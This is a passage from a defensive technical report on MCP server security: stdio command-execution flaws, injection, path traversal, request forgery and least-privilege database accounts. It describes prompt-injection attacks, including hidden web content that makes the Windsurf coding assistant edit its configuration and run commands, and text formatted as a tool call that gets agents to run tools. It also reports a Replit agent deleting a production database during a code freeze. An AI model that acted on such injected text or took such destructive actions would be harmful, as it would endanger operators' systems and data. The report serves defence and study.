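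Official warnings of attacks came later. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use, and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix them. It added the March flaw on 25 March, eight days after the advisory, with a deadline of 8 April. Sysdig saw attacks on CVE-2026-55255, which let users run each other's flows, on 25 June. CISA listed that flaw on 7 July, with a deadline of 10 July. The catalogue is useful for deciding which overdue update to install first, but operators who wait for a listing will often install the update too late.

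Attacks on Langflow continued through the summer and autumn:

- On 24 July, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026) warned of attacks using CVE-2026-0770.
- By 21 August, attackers were using the automatic login flaw CVE-2026-9198, about five weeks after its publication, according to Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026).
- On 1 September, Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, reported attacks using CVE-2026-0768, which also lets strangers run code.
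- On 18 October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported further attempts against a critical flaw.

These reports all concern one popular program, with over 145,000 stars on GitHub, and they record when the first known attacks happened rather than when a typical server was attacked. A little-used database server on a private network may go unnoticed for months. But 20 hours is a sensible planning figure for a server that anyone on the internet can reach, because attackers can scan the whole internet as easily as part of it.

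### A worked example of the delay

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw that lets callers skip the login on the example company's order database server. The company uses a ready-made container image from a separate publisher. The day counts in this table are invented.

| Stage | Days | Length | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the report to the corrected source code | 0–20 | 20 days | Maintainer |
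| From the corrected code to the advisory | 20–22 | 2 days | Maintainer |
| From the advisory to the rebuilt image | 22–25 | 3 days | Image publisher |
| Until somebody at the company notices the image | 25–28 | 3 days | Company |
| Test | 28–30 | 2 days | Company |
| Deployment | 30–31 | 1 day | Company |

The server is vulnerable for 31 days after the report, and the company controls only six of them. The first 22 days are less dangerous because few people know about the flaw, although somebody else may find it or spot the corrected code on day 20. The server remains vulnerable for nine days after the advisory.

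If attackers needed 20 hours, as they did with Langflow in March, they would be ready before the end of day 23. The publisher's image doesn't exist until day 25, so the company would be two days late even if it cut its own six days to zero. Building the image itself from the corrected source code could save most of the publisher's three days, but the company would have to build, test and deploy it in under a day.

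On day 22, the company can reduce access. It could block the faulty function at the reverse proxy, allow connections from fewer machines, or switch the server off. If it switched the server off, staff would be unable to ask the assistant about orders for nine days if the company tested and deployed the image at its usual pace, or for about three if it did so on the day the image appeared. That interruption is reasonable for a server on the open internet with customer records behind it. If the server accepts connections only from the staff assistant's machine, blocking the function and speeding up the test would probably be enough.

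## The dispute over who must check commands that start a local server

The security company OX Security argues that the official SDKs should restrict which commands a client can run to start a local server over the stdio transport. Anthropic and the MCP project consider the existing behaviour correct and leave the checking to whoever builds or runs the application. Because the maintainers don't regard the behaviour as a flaw, operators won't receive a patch for it.

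### How a command becomes a running server

The example company's order database server uses HTTP, so no client starts it. But a developer who wants to try it on a laptop would probably use stdio, with a configuration like this:

```json
{"mcpServers": {
  "orders": {"command": "python", "args": ["orders_server.py"]}}}
```

The host application then goes through these steps:

1. It reads the entry and gives the SDK the command, its arguments and any extra environment variables.
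2. The SDK starts the program as a new process, normally with the rights of the account that runs the host.
3. The client sends its first message. Under Model Context Protocol's current rules, this is either an ordinary request or `server/discover`, which asks which protocol versions the server supports. Older versions begin with a handshake.
4. If the program doesn't answer like an MCP server, the client reports an error.

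The program has already run by step 4. If the command deletes a folder and exits, the folder is gone, and the user sees a connection error.

In the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK, the command is a plain text field, and the SDK runs whatever it contains. However, it withholds most of the host's environment variables, so a password stored in one of those doesn't automatically reach the new process.

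None of this is a problem when the developer writes the entry, because they could have typed the same command into a terminal. But if somebody with fewer rights can change the entry, for example through a web form, a shared file or a model that has processed hostile text, that person can run commands with the rights of the host application's account. On a company server, those rights may include access to stored passwords and other systems.

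A command can also run earlier than users expect, because the client has to start a stdio server to list its tools. Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* shows this in Flowise, an open-source program similar to Langflow. Users share their designs as files, and a design can include a stdio configuration. When someone imports such a design, the page loads a menu of the stdio server's tools, so the Flowise server runs the command before the user has saved or started anything.

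### What OX Security tested

Four OX researchers began the work in November 2025 and published it on 15 April 2026. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, they started with GPT Researcher, a research assistant that lets users add their own stdio servers. Any operating system command entered there ran on the server, even when no MCP server started. They first suspected LangChain's MCP adapter, which GPT Researcher uses, then traced the behaviour to the SDK beneath it.

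The researchers then searched the source code of other products for places where a user's input reached the SDK's command field. When they found one, they tried to run their own command through it. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists the affected products, which the table groups by how the command gets in.

| How the command gets in | Products and CVE numbers |
|---|---|
| The settings are open to anyone who can reach the application | GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langflow (no number) |
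| An ordinary account or key is enough | LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449) |
| The product has a list of allowed commands, but an attacker can get around it | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) |
| Hostile text makes a coding assistant edit its own configuration | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |
| The screen offers only HTTP, but the software behind it still accepts stdio | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015), Letta AI (no number) |

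The logins in the second row vary in strength. Bisheng requires an account but lets anyone register. LiteLLM's founders stress in *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) that an attacker needed a valid API key. Langflow belongs in the first row because its automatic login gave every visitor a token.

In the Windsurf attack, a developer copies a harmless-looking prompt from a website, and the site shows Windsurf different content with hidden instructions. Windsurf then adds a stdio server to its configuration file and starts it without asking the user. Other coding assistants, including Cursor, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, ask at least once before changing their configuration files.

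OX Security also ran commands on six live commercial services. Its paper *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes one of them, Letta AI, a platform for agents with long-term memory. Letta's settings page offered only network transports, but its published source code also accepted stdio. The researchers clicked "Test connection", intercepted the request and changed the transport type to stdio, and Letta's production server ran their command. Letta has since fixed its website.

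### What OX confirmed and what it estimated

The product flaws and the six live services are OX's strongest evidence, because the researchers ran commands in those cases. Others have confirmed part of this evidence. LiteLLM accepted the report and released a fix, and Obsidian found the Flowise flaw separately.

Attackers have also exploited a closely related flaw in LiteLLM. Two functions for testing a tool server before saving it ran whatever command the caller supplied. Any valid key was enough to use them, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026). The blog tech-for-dev reports that CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 9 June 2026.

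The headline figures are much weaker. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* gives three of them:

- **More than 7,000 public servers.** The exact figure is 7,374, from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, according to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*. Shodan can't find stdio servers themselves, only web applications that are able to start one. Whether a stranger can make a particular application do so depends on its version and login settings. OX writes that its method allowed it to take over thousands of servers, but its case studies don't describe testing them one by one.
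- **Up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.** This is an extrapolation from the 7,000 public servers, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. Nobody has counted them.
- **More than 150 million downloads.** flyingpenguin lists 73 million downloads of the Python SDK, 57 million of LiteLLM and 22 million of FastMCP, a library for building MCP programs. The last two depend on the first, so one installation can count more than once. A download also exposes nobody unless the finished program lets an untrusted person choose the command.

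OX has a commercial interest in the larger numbers because it sells tools that check code for security flaws. After the study, it added a feature that detects user input flowing into stdio configurations. flyingpenguin, which strongly supports OX, promotes its author's own gateway as the remedy. Neither interest affects the product flaws, which the vendors could check for themselves.

The study also included a test of MCP marketplaces, which concerns malicious packages rather than who may set a command.

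### Anthropic's reply and the MCP project's policy

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to OX, Anthropic replied that this is how stdio servers work and said "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". It said of attacks through coding assistants that the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic has published no statement on the dispute, so these replies are known only through OX.

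The MCP project sets out its position in Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*, which starts from the fact that client and server may run with equivalent rights on the same machine. A malicious server can run any code because somebody has started it, and a malicious client has full control of the server process. The SDK therefore isn't designed to protect either from the other. The policy concludes: "The SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox." Anyone who runs stdio servers with reduced rights is responsible for enforcing that isolation.

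The project still treats a stdio flaw as a vulnerability if an attacker can reach the same SDK code over a network transport, or if the flaw lets a program escape from a sandbox. It excludes reports whose only effect is that one side can crash or stall the other over stdio.

This policy covers the client and the server, but most of OX's cases involve a third person, such as the user of a web application, who supplies the command. At Letta AI, customers could set the command, although nobody had meant to let them run programs on Letta's servers. The usual answer is that whoever can edit the configuration is by definition allowed to run programs on the machine, which is true on a developer's laptop but not at Letta.

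Model Context Protocol's security guidance addresses the problem more directly. It describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable" but warns about services that start servers on behalf of a web page, because an attacker who takes over the page can make the service run commands. It recommends that such services sandbox the processes they start, log every launch and require extra authorisation for dangerous commands.

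The guidance has a firmer rule for applications that install a local server with one click. They must show the exact command in full, warn that it runs code on the user's machine, and wait for approval. The rule goes back to a July 2025 proposal, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025), so the project knew of the danger well before OX began its study. Delimarsky accepts that users may approve a malicious command anyway.

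A consent dialog works only when the person who sees it is the one at risk. On a shared web platform, the attacker fills in the form and would approve the command. The company that owns the server is at risk but never sees the dialog.

Other maintainers answered OX much as Anthropic did. LangChain holds the application's author responsible for checking input from untrusted sources, and FastMCP points out that the specification requires the transport to start a process. Some vendors replied that they run the commands in a sandbox. OX agrees that this protects other customers' data, but notes that an intruder could still mine cryptocurrency on the vendor's machines or send traffic through them.

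### Whether the SDK could check the commands

The MCP project's best argument is that an SDK can't determine from a command's text whether it is safe to run. `python orders_server.py` normally starts the order database server, but the same command could destroy data if somebody has replaced the file with malicious code. The transport's purpose is also to start local programs, so strict limits on commands would stop people from running servers they wrote themselves.

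Python's `subprocess` module runs any command it receives, and few people would call that a vulnerability. But developers who use `subprocess` know that it runs commands, whereas the SDK's `StdioServerParameters` looks more like a set of connection details. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the software company Reputation, told VentureBeat that companies should treat stdio as "a privileged execution surface, not a connector".

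The record supports OX's claim that developers easily miss this. The same mistake appeared in more than a dozen products, and other researchers had already reported it separately in LibreChat, WeKnora and MCP Inspector. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) reports that few developers had tried to filter the commands. Because so many teams made the same mistake, better documentation alone probably won't solve the problem.

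OX proposed three changes to the SDKs: a list of permitted commands, a warning flag and launching only from manifests.

**Command lists.** OX wants the SDKs to block high-risk programs such as `bash`, `powershell`, `curl` and `rm` by default. Flowise had a stricter rule that permitted only `node`, `npx`, `python`, `python3` and `docker`, and it also rejected special characters and suspicious file paths. All five permitted programs exist to run other code, and OX still got past the check with an `npx` option that runs any command.

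Obsidian's earlier bypass used the normal behavior of `npx`, which downloads and runs packages, including ones an attacker has published. Flowise then blocked the options involved, but Obsidian found that an environment variable had the same effect as one of them. Version 3.1.2, the latest at the time, was still vulnerable. Obsidian chose not to report this last bypass, reasoning that fixing bypasses one at a time would never end.

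OX Security's *Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) & Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625)* presents these failures as proof that developers can't solve the problem by filtering input. The failures weaken OX's own proposal just as much, because an SDK's list of allowed commands would also have to include `python` and `npx`. A default list would stop the crudest attacks and might alert some developers to the risk, but it could also make others think they were safe.

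A warning flag would require developers to set something like `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True` before a command could come from user input. This wouldn't stop an attack on a product that sets the flag, but its developer would have seen the warning. The SDK receives the command as text, which doesn't show whether a programmer or a user wrote it. It would therefore have to require the flag every time, and developers would soon copy it from tutorials without thinking. Even so, the change would be easy to make, and the MCP project has given no detailed public reason for rejecting it.

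**Manifest-only launching.** The SDK would start only servers described in a manifest, a file prepared in advance, and would no longer accept free-form commands. This is the strongest of the three, because a user could choose a server but not write a command. Developers would still need a way to add manifests for their own servers. If a web application let its users upload manifests, the original problem would return.

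A product developer can have most of this benefit now, without any change to the SDK:

```python
SERVERS = {
    "calendar": StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["calendar_server.py"]),
    "parcels":  StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["parcels_server.py"]),
}
params = SERVERS[choice]   # the user picks a name and never supplies a command
```

The arguments are fixed along with the command, which Flowise's list didn't achieve. A request for any other name fails before a process starts.

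Obsidian's rule is more useful than either side's general position. It classifies stdio as a vulnerability when a less trusted person or file can influence what a more trusted system launches, without a permission check, sandbox or explicit approval. Under this rule, a developer's own configuration is safe, but a shared platform that lets any user add a stdio server is vulnerable.

Tools built for one person's laptop are harder to judge. The maintainers of GPT Researcher, Agent Zero, Langchain-Chatchat and Jaaz treated the reported behaviour as expected for a local tool. Under Obsidian's rule, an operator who moves such a tool to a company server has to add the login and isolation that the maintainers left out.

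### Changes since April 2026

Since stable version 1.83.7, LiteLLM has let only administrators add a stdio server. Bisheng and DocsGPT have released fixes, and Obsidian reports that Windsurf has fixed its flaw. Upsonic added a warning but still runs the commands.

Model Context Protocol's list of changes for the July 2026 version contains no restriction on what stdio may launch. The Python SDK still has its free-form command field, as does the beta of the next TypeScript SDK, according to Model Context Protocol's *client/stdio*.

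Anthropic revised the security policy to advise caution with stdio adapters nine days after OX first wrote to the company, well before publication. OX's researchers told VentureBeat that this "didn't fix anything", while Rees called it a meaningful step. The revision helps developers who read the policy, but those who made this mistake probably hadn't thought to check it.

A later change could come from the MCP project's Security Interest Group, an open forum that examines threats and passes proposals to the teams responsible. The group's remit includes how to isolate stdio processes and how clients can verify the programs they start.

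### What falls to each party

The two sides disagree mostly about the SDK's author. They expect similar things of everyone else.

| Party | On the MCP project's view | On OX's view |
|---|---|---|
| SDK author | Run the configured command, document the risk, and fix flaws that attackers can reach over a network | Replace free-form commands with manifests, block risky programs and require a flag for exceptions |
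| Product developer | Decide who may set a command, and keep untrusted input out of it | The same until the SDKs change; afterwards, avoid turning the protections off |
| Operator | Control who can edit configurations, and enforce isolation for servers with reduced rights | Keep such products off the internet, sandbox them, install fixes and disable those that have none |

Operators gain little by waiting for the dispute to end, because a change to the SDKs would reach installed products only through later upgrades.

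Self-hosting can also mean less secure defaults. Flowise disables stdio in its cloud service but enables it by default in the version that customers install. Operators can turn it off by setting `CUSTOM_MCP_PROTOCOL=sse`, which Obsidian considers the most effective protection for anyone who doesn't need local servers.

The example company is both a developer and an operator. Its staff assistant uses LangChain's adapter, which accepts stdio as well as HTTP. Suppose its programmers add a page where employees can connect more tool servers by entering a web address. If the code behind the page passes the whole request to the adapter, an employee could change the transport type to stdio, as OX did at Letta AI, and run commands on the assistant's machine. Hiding the stdio option on the page wouldn't prevent this. The code should take only the address from the request and set the transport to HTTP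 itself.

As an operator, the company should find out which of its installed products can start stdio servers and who may configure them. It should turn the feature off where nobody uses it and restrict it to administrators elsewhere. An attacker who stole an administrator's password could still run commands, so those products also need a sandbox that holds few secrets.

VentureBeat suggests finding stdio servers on developers' laptops by searching home directories for files such as `mcp.json`, then reviewing each command in them. Vulnerability scanners won't do this, and they may also miss the same mistake in the staff assistant, because the CVE numbers from OX's study are for particular products. The company's programmers have to search their own code for every place that sets the SDK's command field and trace where the value comes from.

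## Tool code and the checks it must make

An outsider may influence the inputs to a server's tools as well as the command that starts a local server. Each tool on the order database server takes inputs, such as a query, a region or a file name, and a model usually writes them. The tool's code has to stop those inputs from making the tool do more than it is meant to do.

### Why a model's inputs are untrusted

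A tool's schema offers little protection because it mostly checks types. A web address, a file path and a database command are all text, so a call can match the schema and still do harm.

The inputs the model writes for the tools can be unsafe even though the example company trusts its employees, because the model draws on everything it has read, including text from outsiders. For example, customers can leave a delivery note with an order, and the assistant reads the note when it looks up the order. A prompt injection in the note could shape the model's next query. Pluto Security, which found a way to attack the MCP server of the software-building service CircleCI, lists source files, GitHub issues and build logs as other places where outsiders can put such text.

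A model can also make a dangerous mistake without any attacker. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) reports that a Replit coding agent deleted a production database with more than 1,200 executives' records during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Checking the format of the agent's commands would probably not have helped, because a command to delete data can be well formed.

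Callers can also bypass the model. PortSwigger, which makes security testing tools, warns in its course *MCP server vulnerabilities* that hiding a tool from some users doesn't stop them from calling it.

An attacker may not have to convince the model that a tool call makes sense. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) asked a model to repeat text formatted as a tool call. The agent framework treated the repeated text as a real call and ran the tool with the attacker's inputs. The attack worked in six frameworks, including LangGraph and CrewAI. In the published example, a small model refused the first request, complied with the second, and refused again after the tool had run. Newer models may resist better, but the inputs a tool receives don't show which model wrote them or why.

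### SQL injection and command injection

In an injection flaw, the program joins an input to a command, and part of the input becomes part of the command. Suppose the company's programmers write a tool that counts orders by region:

```python
# Unsafe: the region becomes part of the command
db.execute(f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE region = '{region}'")

# Safe: the database receives the region separately, as a value
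db.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders WHERE region = %s", [region])
```

In the first version, a region name that contains a quotation mark can end the value early and add conditions or commands to the query. The second version is a parameterised query, in which the database receives the command before it processes the value, so it searches for a region with that odd name and finds none.

Query parameters work for values but not for the names of tables or databases, which the code should check against a list of permitted names. They also can't protect a tool such as `execute_sql`, whose input is the whole command, so the operator has to limit what the database account can do.

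Command injection is the same mistake with an operating system command. A tool that converts reports to PDF might put a file name into a command and pass that command to a shell, which treats some characters as the start of another command. *MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that some MCP servers insert unchecked model-written inputs into shell commands and SQL queries.

The remedy is to start the program directly, without a shell, and pass each input as a separate argument. The program may still read an input that begins with a dash as one of its own options, a flaw called argument injection. A tool can reject such inputs or put the end-of-options marker that many programs accept before them. Researchers at the security company Cyata found argument injection in the `git_diff` tool of Anthropic's Git server, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had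 some worrying security flaws*. Anthropic fixed it in version 2025.12.18.

Some tools exist to run commands, and input checks can't make them safe for strangers to use. The operator has to decide whether to offer these tools and, if it does, run them in a sandbox.

### Path traversal

In path traversal, a caller supplies a file path that leads outside the folder the tool is supposed to stay in. The best-known method uses `..`, which means "one folder up". A symbolic link, a file that points to another location, can have the same effect.

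The Filesystem server, one of the MCP project's own examples, blocked the use of `..` to leave a permitted folder but had two flaws, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025). It checked only whether a requested path began with the permitted folder's path, so if a user permitted `/home/user/Public`, the model could also open `/home/user/PublicNotAllowed`. The server also detected forbidden symbolic links and raised an error, but its code caught the error and continued. Version 2025.7.1 fixed both flaws.

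A tool that reads reports from one folder can avoid these mistakes by working out the real location first:

```python
base = Path("/srv/reports").resolve()
target = (base / name).resolve()     # follows ".." and symbolic links
if not target.is_relative_to(base):  # compares whole folder names
    raise ValueError("outside the reports folder")
```

Someone who can change links on the machine could still swap one in after the check but before the tool opens the file, so the container should hold few files.

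Writing files is more dangerous than reading them, because an attacker can overwrite a file that the machine later runs. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* describes this risk in mcp-atlassian, a server with over four million downloads that connects models to Atlassian's workplace products. One tool saved attachments to whatever path the caller supplied. Together with a request forgery flaw, this let anyone on the same local network run code as root with two requests and no login. Versions before 0.17.0 have both flaws.

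### Server-side request forgery

Tools that fetch web pages, images or documents are open to server-side request forgery (SSRF) if a caller can pick the address, because the request comes from the server. The caller could use such a tool to reach internal websites and programs that listen only on loopback. On a cloud machine, the caller could also reach the metadata service at `169.254.169.254`, which can give out the machine's cloud credentials.

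*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) sets out the necessary checks. It is one researcher's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, not a standard, and it expired on 3 December 2026, but its technical advice is sound:

1. Look up the numerical address behind the name, and reject private, loopback and other internal ranges.
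2. Make this check when connecting, because DNS rebinding can change the address after an earlier check.
3. Don't follow redirects, or repeat the whole check for each new address.

The tool should also accept only `http` and `https` addresses. Ananto and colleagues tested a server that takes screenshots of web pages and found that it accepted `file:` addresses, which open files on the server's own disk. The tool returned a picture of the file's contents.

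These checks are easy to get wrong. On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed a request forgery flaw in mcp-fetch-server, rated 9.2 out of 10. The fault was in the two functions that validate addresses, so the developer had seen the danger but written a defence that didn't work. Version 1.2.0 fixes it. A tool that needs only a few destinations can use a short list of permitted hosts, which is simpler than recognising every internal address. Outbound filtering provides a second barrier if the code fails.

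### Akamai's review of official servers

Akamai, a company that delivers and protects websites, reviewed about 300 official MCP servers and presented the results at two security conferences in 2026. Its researchers used AI to help build an automated tool that copied each server and searched it for flaws. They wanted to know how each server handled logins and permissions, what its tools could do, and how it passed commands to the database or service behind it. They found vulnerabilities in three widely used projects.

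| Server | Missing check | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris (CVE-2025-66335) | The server didn't check the database name, which it added to the query | Apache released a patch on 30 December 2025 |
| Apache Pinot (CVE-2026-49257) | The server required no login over HTTP and checked only that a query began with `SELECT` | StarTree, which makes the server, added an optional login in October 2025 |
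| Alibaba RDS (CVE-2026-9680) | The server required no login for a tool that searches descriptions of tables | Alibaba declined to fix it |

The Doris server had the most elaborate defences of the three. It verified each user's token, assigned a clearance level and validated queries. But its query function took five inputs and had no check for one of them, `db_name`. The server put this input in front of the query, and the validator examined only the first part of the combined text, so a caller could hide a whole SQL command in the database name. Asking only whether a server validates its queries would miss this flaw. It is better to list every input of every tool and find the check for each.

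The Pinot flaw received the maximum severity of 10.0 because the server listened on `0.0.0.0` and had a weak query check, so any stranger who could reach it could read any table. The optional login keeps strangers out, but Akamai found that the weak query check was still in the code. An employee with a valid login could therefore read tables that the operator never meant to offer.

Alibaba's tool reveals table names and structures, but not the data in the tables. This is less serious than exposing the data, though an attacker can use them to work out where to look. Every version has the flaw, so operators have to put their own login in front of the server or block outside access to its port.

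Akamai's review doesn't show that only three of about 300 servers were flawed. Akamai calls the three "representative samples of a broader problem" and doesn't say how many servers passed. Its stronger evidence is that experienced database projects published servers with such basic mistakes.

### The study that confirmed 253 bugs

Ananto and colleagues provide better numbers, because they started from a large collection of servers and described what they excluded. Their study, from October 2026, began with 13,875 records in MCPCorpus, a public dataset:

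| Stage | Left |
|---|---|
| Records in the dataset | 13,875 |
| Active servers with at least ten GitHub stars, without duplicates | 2,222 |
| Written in Python or JavaScript | 1,847 |
| Offering at least one tool that the researchers could identify | 1,404 |
| Completing at least one tool call successfully in the test | 273 |

The last step removed most of the servers, often because they failed to build or needed a password or database the researchers didn't have.

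The researchers tested the 273 servers by fuzzing, which means running a program with many unusual inputs. Ordinary fuzzing looks for crashes, but a tool can open a forbidden file without crashing. Their testing program, ToFu, therefore used a language model to read each tool's description, pick suitable checks from a set of 74 and write the first test inputs. Fixed rules, not the model, determined whether a tool had failed, for example by comparing the files it opened with the folder it was supposed to use. The researchers tested each tool for 60 seconds and also tested 34 servers for 24 hours each.

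This produced 508 candidate bugs. The researchers then reproduced the bugs by hand and read the code to work out what each server was for, so that they didn't count intended behavior, such as a script runner running scripts, as a bug. They rejected 103 candidates as harmless and merged 152 duplicates, which left 253 bugs. Because one bug can affect several tools, these affected 343 tools in 118 of the 273 servers (43%).

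| Type | Bugs | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | 115 | The tool returns part of its input unchanged, which can run as code if a browser displays it |
| Path traversal | 64 | The tool reads or writes files outside its folder |
| Log injection | 58 | Line breaks in an input create false log entries |
| Request forgery | 7 | The tool connects to an address it should refuse |
| Data theft | 5 | One call reads a sensitive file and sends it out |
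| Command injection | 3 | The tool runs part of an input as a command |
| Leftover file | 1 | The tool leaves a temporary file behind |

The 43% is higher than the share of servers that an attacker could take over, because more than two-thirds of the bugs are reflected output or log injection, which often do little harm. The researchers rate log injection as low impact when the log contains only debugging messages. Path traversal is the most worrying result because it is common and serious. The test machine was also affected: one server deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions that didn't belong to it.

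The total is also incomplete. Across three identical runs, the counts differed by only about 2%, but the bugs found varied from run to run, so a minute of testing finds only a sample. Turning on all 74 checks for every tool revealed 13 more real bugs, along with many false alarms.

The study confirmed no cases of SQL injection, but this is little evidence of how common the flaw is, because many servers that need a database dropped out before the test. Akamai found SQL injection in servers of this kind. An order database server like the example company's would probably have dropped out too.

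### The same request forgery flaw in unrelated servers

Five unrelated organisations fixed request forgery flaws in their MCP servers after Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher who also wrote the draft on MCP security, reported them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, names the organisations as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

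The best-documented case is Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases. According to *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), a record in the US National Vulnerability Database, the toolbox cleaned the inputs that callers supplied, but the code that made the connection followed redirects and never checked the IP address. A caller could supply a path that led to a redirect, and the server would follow it to an internal system. The flaw is rated 8.0 for severity and affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google added lists of permitted and blocked addresses and a defence against DNS rebinding.

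The same product had another flaw in how it handled web addresses. Secure ISS, a security company, describes how a caller could get from a permitted path such as `/api/v1/users` to `/admin/secrets`. Google fixed this in version 1.3.0. Operators who upgraded only to that version were still exposed to the request forgery flaw.

JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documents. One checked the address against a list of permitted sites, but the other fetched any address. Although JPMorgan had copied the component from an AWS project, the AWS version never fetched an address supplied by the caller. The flaw therefore appeared after the copying.

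Mohiuddin predicted in May that teams with no code in common would make this mistake, and the five cases fit that prediction. The teams seem to have copied a design in which the tool takes an input called `url` and passes it to a standard library, which connects to any address and often follows redirects. Ordinary tests don't reveal the problem because ordinary users don't request internal addresses. The same gap came to light in September 2026 in a PHP toolkit unrelated to these servers. *Laravel AI SDK and Laravel MCP Security Fixes* (Barnes, 2026) reports that two of the toolkit's adapters fetched addresses from callers without checking them.

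But Mohiuddin was looking for this flaw, so his cases don't show how common it is. Ananto and colleagues confirmed only seven request forgery bugs in 273 servers, though they missed at least five more in a single WordPress server. Severity also varies. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) reports a rating of only 2.7 for a similar flaw in a tool from the security company Rapid7.

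Developers should put the address check in one function that every tool must use. At JPMorgan, one tool had a check, but the tool beside it didn't. Operators who find a request forgery flaw in one tool should look for it in the server's other tools before considering the problem solved.

### A read-only rule for the order database

Staff at the example company only need to read orders, so the company wants its `execute_sql` tool to be read-only. Many servers enforce such a rule by inspecting the query's text, as Pinot's did:

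```python
if not query.strip().upper().startswith("SELECT"):
    raise ValueError("read-only")
```

This check fails in several ways. A query can contain a `SELECT` command followed by one that deletes rows. In the PostgreSQL database system, a single `SELECT` can also create a table or call a function that changes data. A stricter check can reject queries with more than one command, but the query's text alone doesn't show what a function does. Hildebrand (2026) gave a conference talk about this weakness, *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*.

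The alternative is a database account that can't write. An administrator can create one in PostgreSQL with two commands:

```sql
CREATE ROLE orders_reader LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT SELECT (id, region, shipped, due) ON orders TO orders_reader;
```

The second command lets the account read four columns of one table. Suppose the tool has the weak text check, and the model writes a query that starts with `SELECT` and then deletes last year's orders:

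1. The tool looks at the first word and lets the query through.
2. The database reads both commands and looks up what the account may do.
3. If the account can write, the database deletes the orders. If the tool uses `orders_reader`, the database refuses with a "permission denied" error.

The second defence still works when the first fails, because the database checks the account's rights against the operation it is about to perform, however the caller worded the query. This applies whether the bad query came from an attacker, a model's mistake or a bug in the tool. The text check can stay because it gives the model a clearer error message, but it is no longer needed to protect the orders.

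A server can also run each query in a read-only transaction, in which the database rejects changes. This is better than inspecting the query text, but a caller who can send several commands may be able to end the transaction and start an ordinary one. PostgreSQL's `default_transaction_read_only` setting has a similar weakness, because the session can switch it off. Restricting the database account's rights avoids this weakness, because an account can't give itself new rights this way.

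The read-only account has limits of its own:

- It can read everything it has permission to read. The four columns in the example leave out customers' names and their delivery notes, which also stops the notes from reaching the model through this tool.
- It can run functions that other people wrote, and some functions work with their owner's rights. The administrator should withdraw access to any that change data.
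- On PostgreSQL versions before 15, and on databases upgraded from them, every account may be able to create tables in the default schema until the administrator removes that right.
- It can slow the database down with a very large query.

The database administrator has to create this account, because the tool's author has no access to the company's database and doesn't know which tables matter. The author can list the rights that each tool needs and keep the server from starting if the account has more. Once the account exists, the company's operations team has to replace the old password in the server's settings with the new one.

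If staff later need a tool that changes delivery dates, it should have its own server process and a separate account that can update only the delivery-date column. Google Cloud's *Use the Cloud SQL remote MCP server* lists `execute_sql` and `execute_sql_readonly` as separate tools on Google's hosted server for Cloud SQL databases. Separate names let a host application allow one and block the other. But a name doesn't show how a server enforces the limit, so operators should test any tool labeled "read-only".

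### The gap between the tool's author and the database team

In many companies nobody creates the limited account, because each side assumes that the other has limited the tool's access. The tool's author writes for thousands of databases and expects each operator to supply an account with suitable rights. When the database team is asked for access for "the read-only orders tool", it assumes that the tool blocks changes and hands over the web shop's existing account, which can write to every table. Both assumptions are reasonable, but together they leave a text check as the only barrier between the model and the company's data.

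Akamai points out that the MCP specification leaves developers to choose how a server logs in to its database and what rights it has there. Syed's draft describes a similar gap between the server and the host application, where the host relies on the server to limit what its tools do and the server relies on the host to send checked inputs.

The example company can close the gap by putting the request for an account in writing, with the tables, columns and operations that the tool needs. The database team can then grant exactly those rights without knowing anything about MCP. Afterwards, somebody should log in with the tool's own account and try these commands:

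```sql
UPDATE orders SET due = due WHERE false;
DELETE FROM orders WHERE false;
```

Neither command matches any rows, so they are harmless even if the account has too many rights. PostgreSQL should refuse both. If it accepts either one, the tool can change the orders, regardless of its documentation.

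## Adapters and the credentials they carry

A read-only account limits what the order database server can change, but it doesn't identify the employee to the database. That information is usually lost in one of the adapters between the two. Adapters also hold their own passwords and tokens, so a call that passes through one can end up with more rights than the person who started it.

### Four kinds of adapter

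| Kind | What it joins | Credentials it usually holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework adapter | Tool servers and an agent framework | A token for each tool server | LangChain's MCP adapter |
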